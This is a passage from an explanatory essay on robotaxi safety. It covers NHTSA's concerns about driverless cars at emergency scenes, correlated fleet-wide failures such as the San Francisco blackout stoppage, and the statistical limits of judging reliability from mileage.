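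Which part was learned may not matter for public safety, but it matters a great deal for the dispute about learning, which these recalls can't settle. Regulators could ask companies to state whether a faulty component was trained, and whether retraining or a new rule corrected it.

### Emergency scenes

Zoox's accident with smoke was one of many encounters between driverless cars and emergency services. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of these cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some drove into active emergency scenes, and others blocked ambulances and firefighters or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and asked developers to explain their solutions at meetings before the end of the month. The letter went to the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo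 called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets it as aimed at Waymo.

NHTSA also rejected a common excuse, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Whether they are rare depends on how many miles are driven. If a car encounters one every 20,000 miles, an ordinary driver might go more than a year without seeing one, but a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will encounter 100 a week, too many for its developer to treat as exceptional.

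The letter gives no count of incidents or encounters, so it can't show how often the cars fail or whether they do worse than human drivers. It also doesn't attribute the failures to learning. It does describe a harm that crash statistics leave out. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station may delay an engine by several minutes without hitting anything.

### Failures across a whole fleet

Crash averages also don't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck each evening. If they fail independently, an average of one gets stuck per evening, and the chance of ten or more getting stuck on the same evening is about 1 in 10 million. Now suppose they share a fault that makes all 1,000 get stuck on one evening in 1,000. The average is still one stuck car per evening, but about once every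 three years the whole fleet blocks the streets at once.

Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same way when they meet the same conditions. The freeway recall provides direct evidence. Waymo's report dates 13 entries into construction zones in April and May 2026, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The entries were clustered because if one car mishandled a closure, the next was likely to do the same. Human drivers would have varied more in how they responded.

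San Francisco had a larger failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets, some of them at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. The cars sent so many requests at once that the replies came too slowly.

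Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute from cars that need help, and normally receive ten. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to answer. Waiting is a sensible precaution for each car, just as there was a reason for each Waymo's honking in the noisy car park, but together the waiting cars block the roads. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem, because a remote worker would answer immediately.

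In spring 2026, many of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan at about the same time. The problem appears to have begun inside the system, and police initially blamed a malfunction there, but this is too little information to identify the faulty component. Neither city's failure is evidence that a learned policy made a bad driving decision. Both show that a fleet can depend on something its cars share, such as remote staff or a central computer.

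The 3/n rule is also less reliable when failures share a cause, because it treats each mile as a separate trial. A thousand cars driving in the same city during a blackout amount to one trial of how the fleet copes with blackouts, so n should be the number of blackouts. A company that has gone a year without a fleet-wide stoppage of any kind can rule out only a rate above about three a year, whether its cars drove 1 million miles or 100 million.

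Developers can reduce some of this risk by releasing software to a small part of the fleet first, as Waymo did with the school-bus fix. If 5 per cent of 1,000 cars receive a faulty update, 50 may stop rather than all 1,000. A staged release doesn't help in a power cut, which affects cars running every version at once. To handle a power cut, cars need a way to clear a junction without remote help, and developers need to test the remote service under load. They can do this without any driving by sending the service a thousand simulated requests in the same minute.
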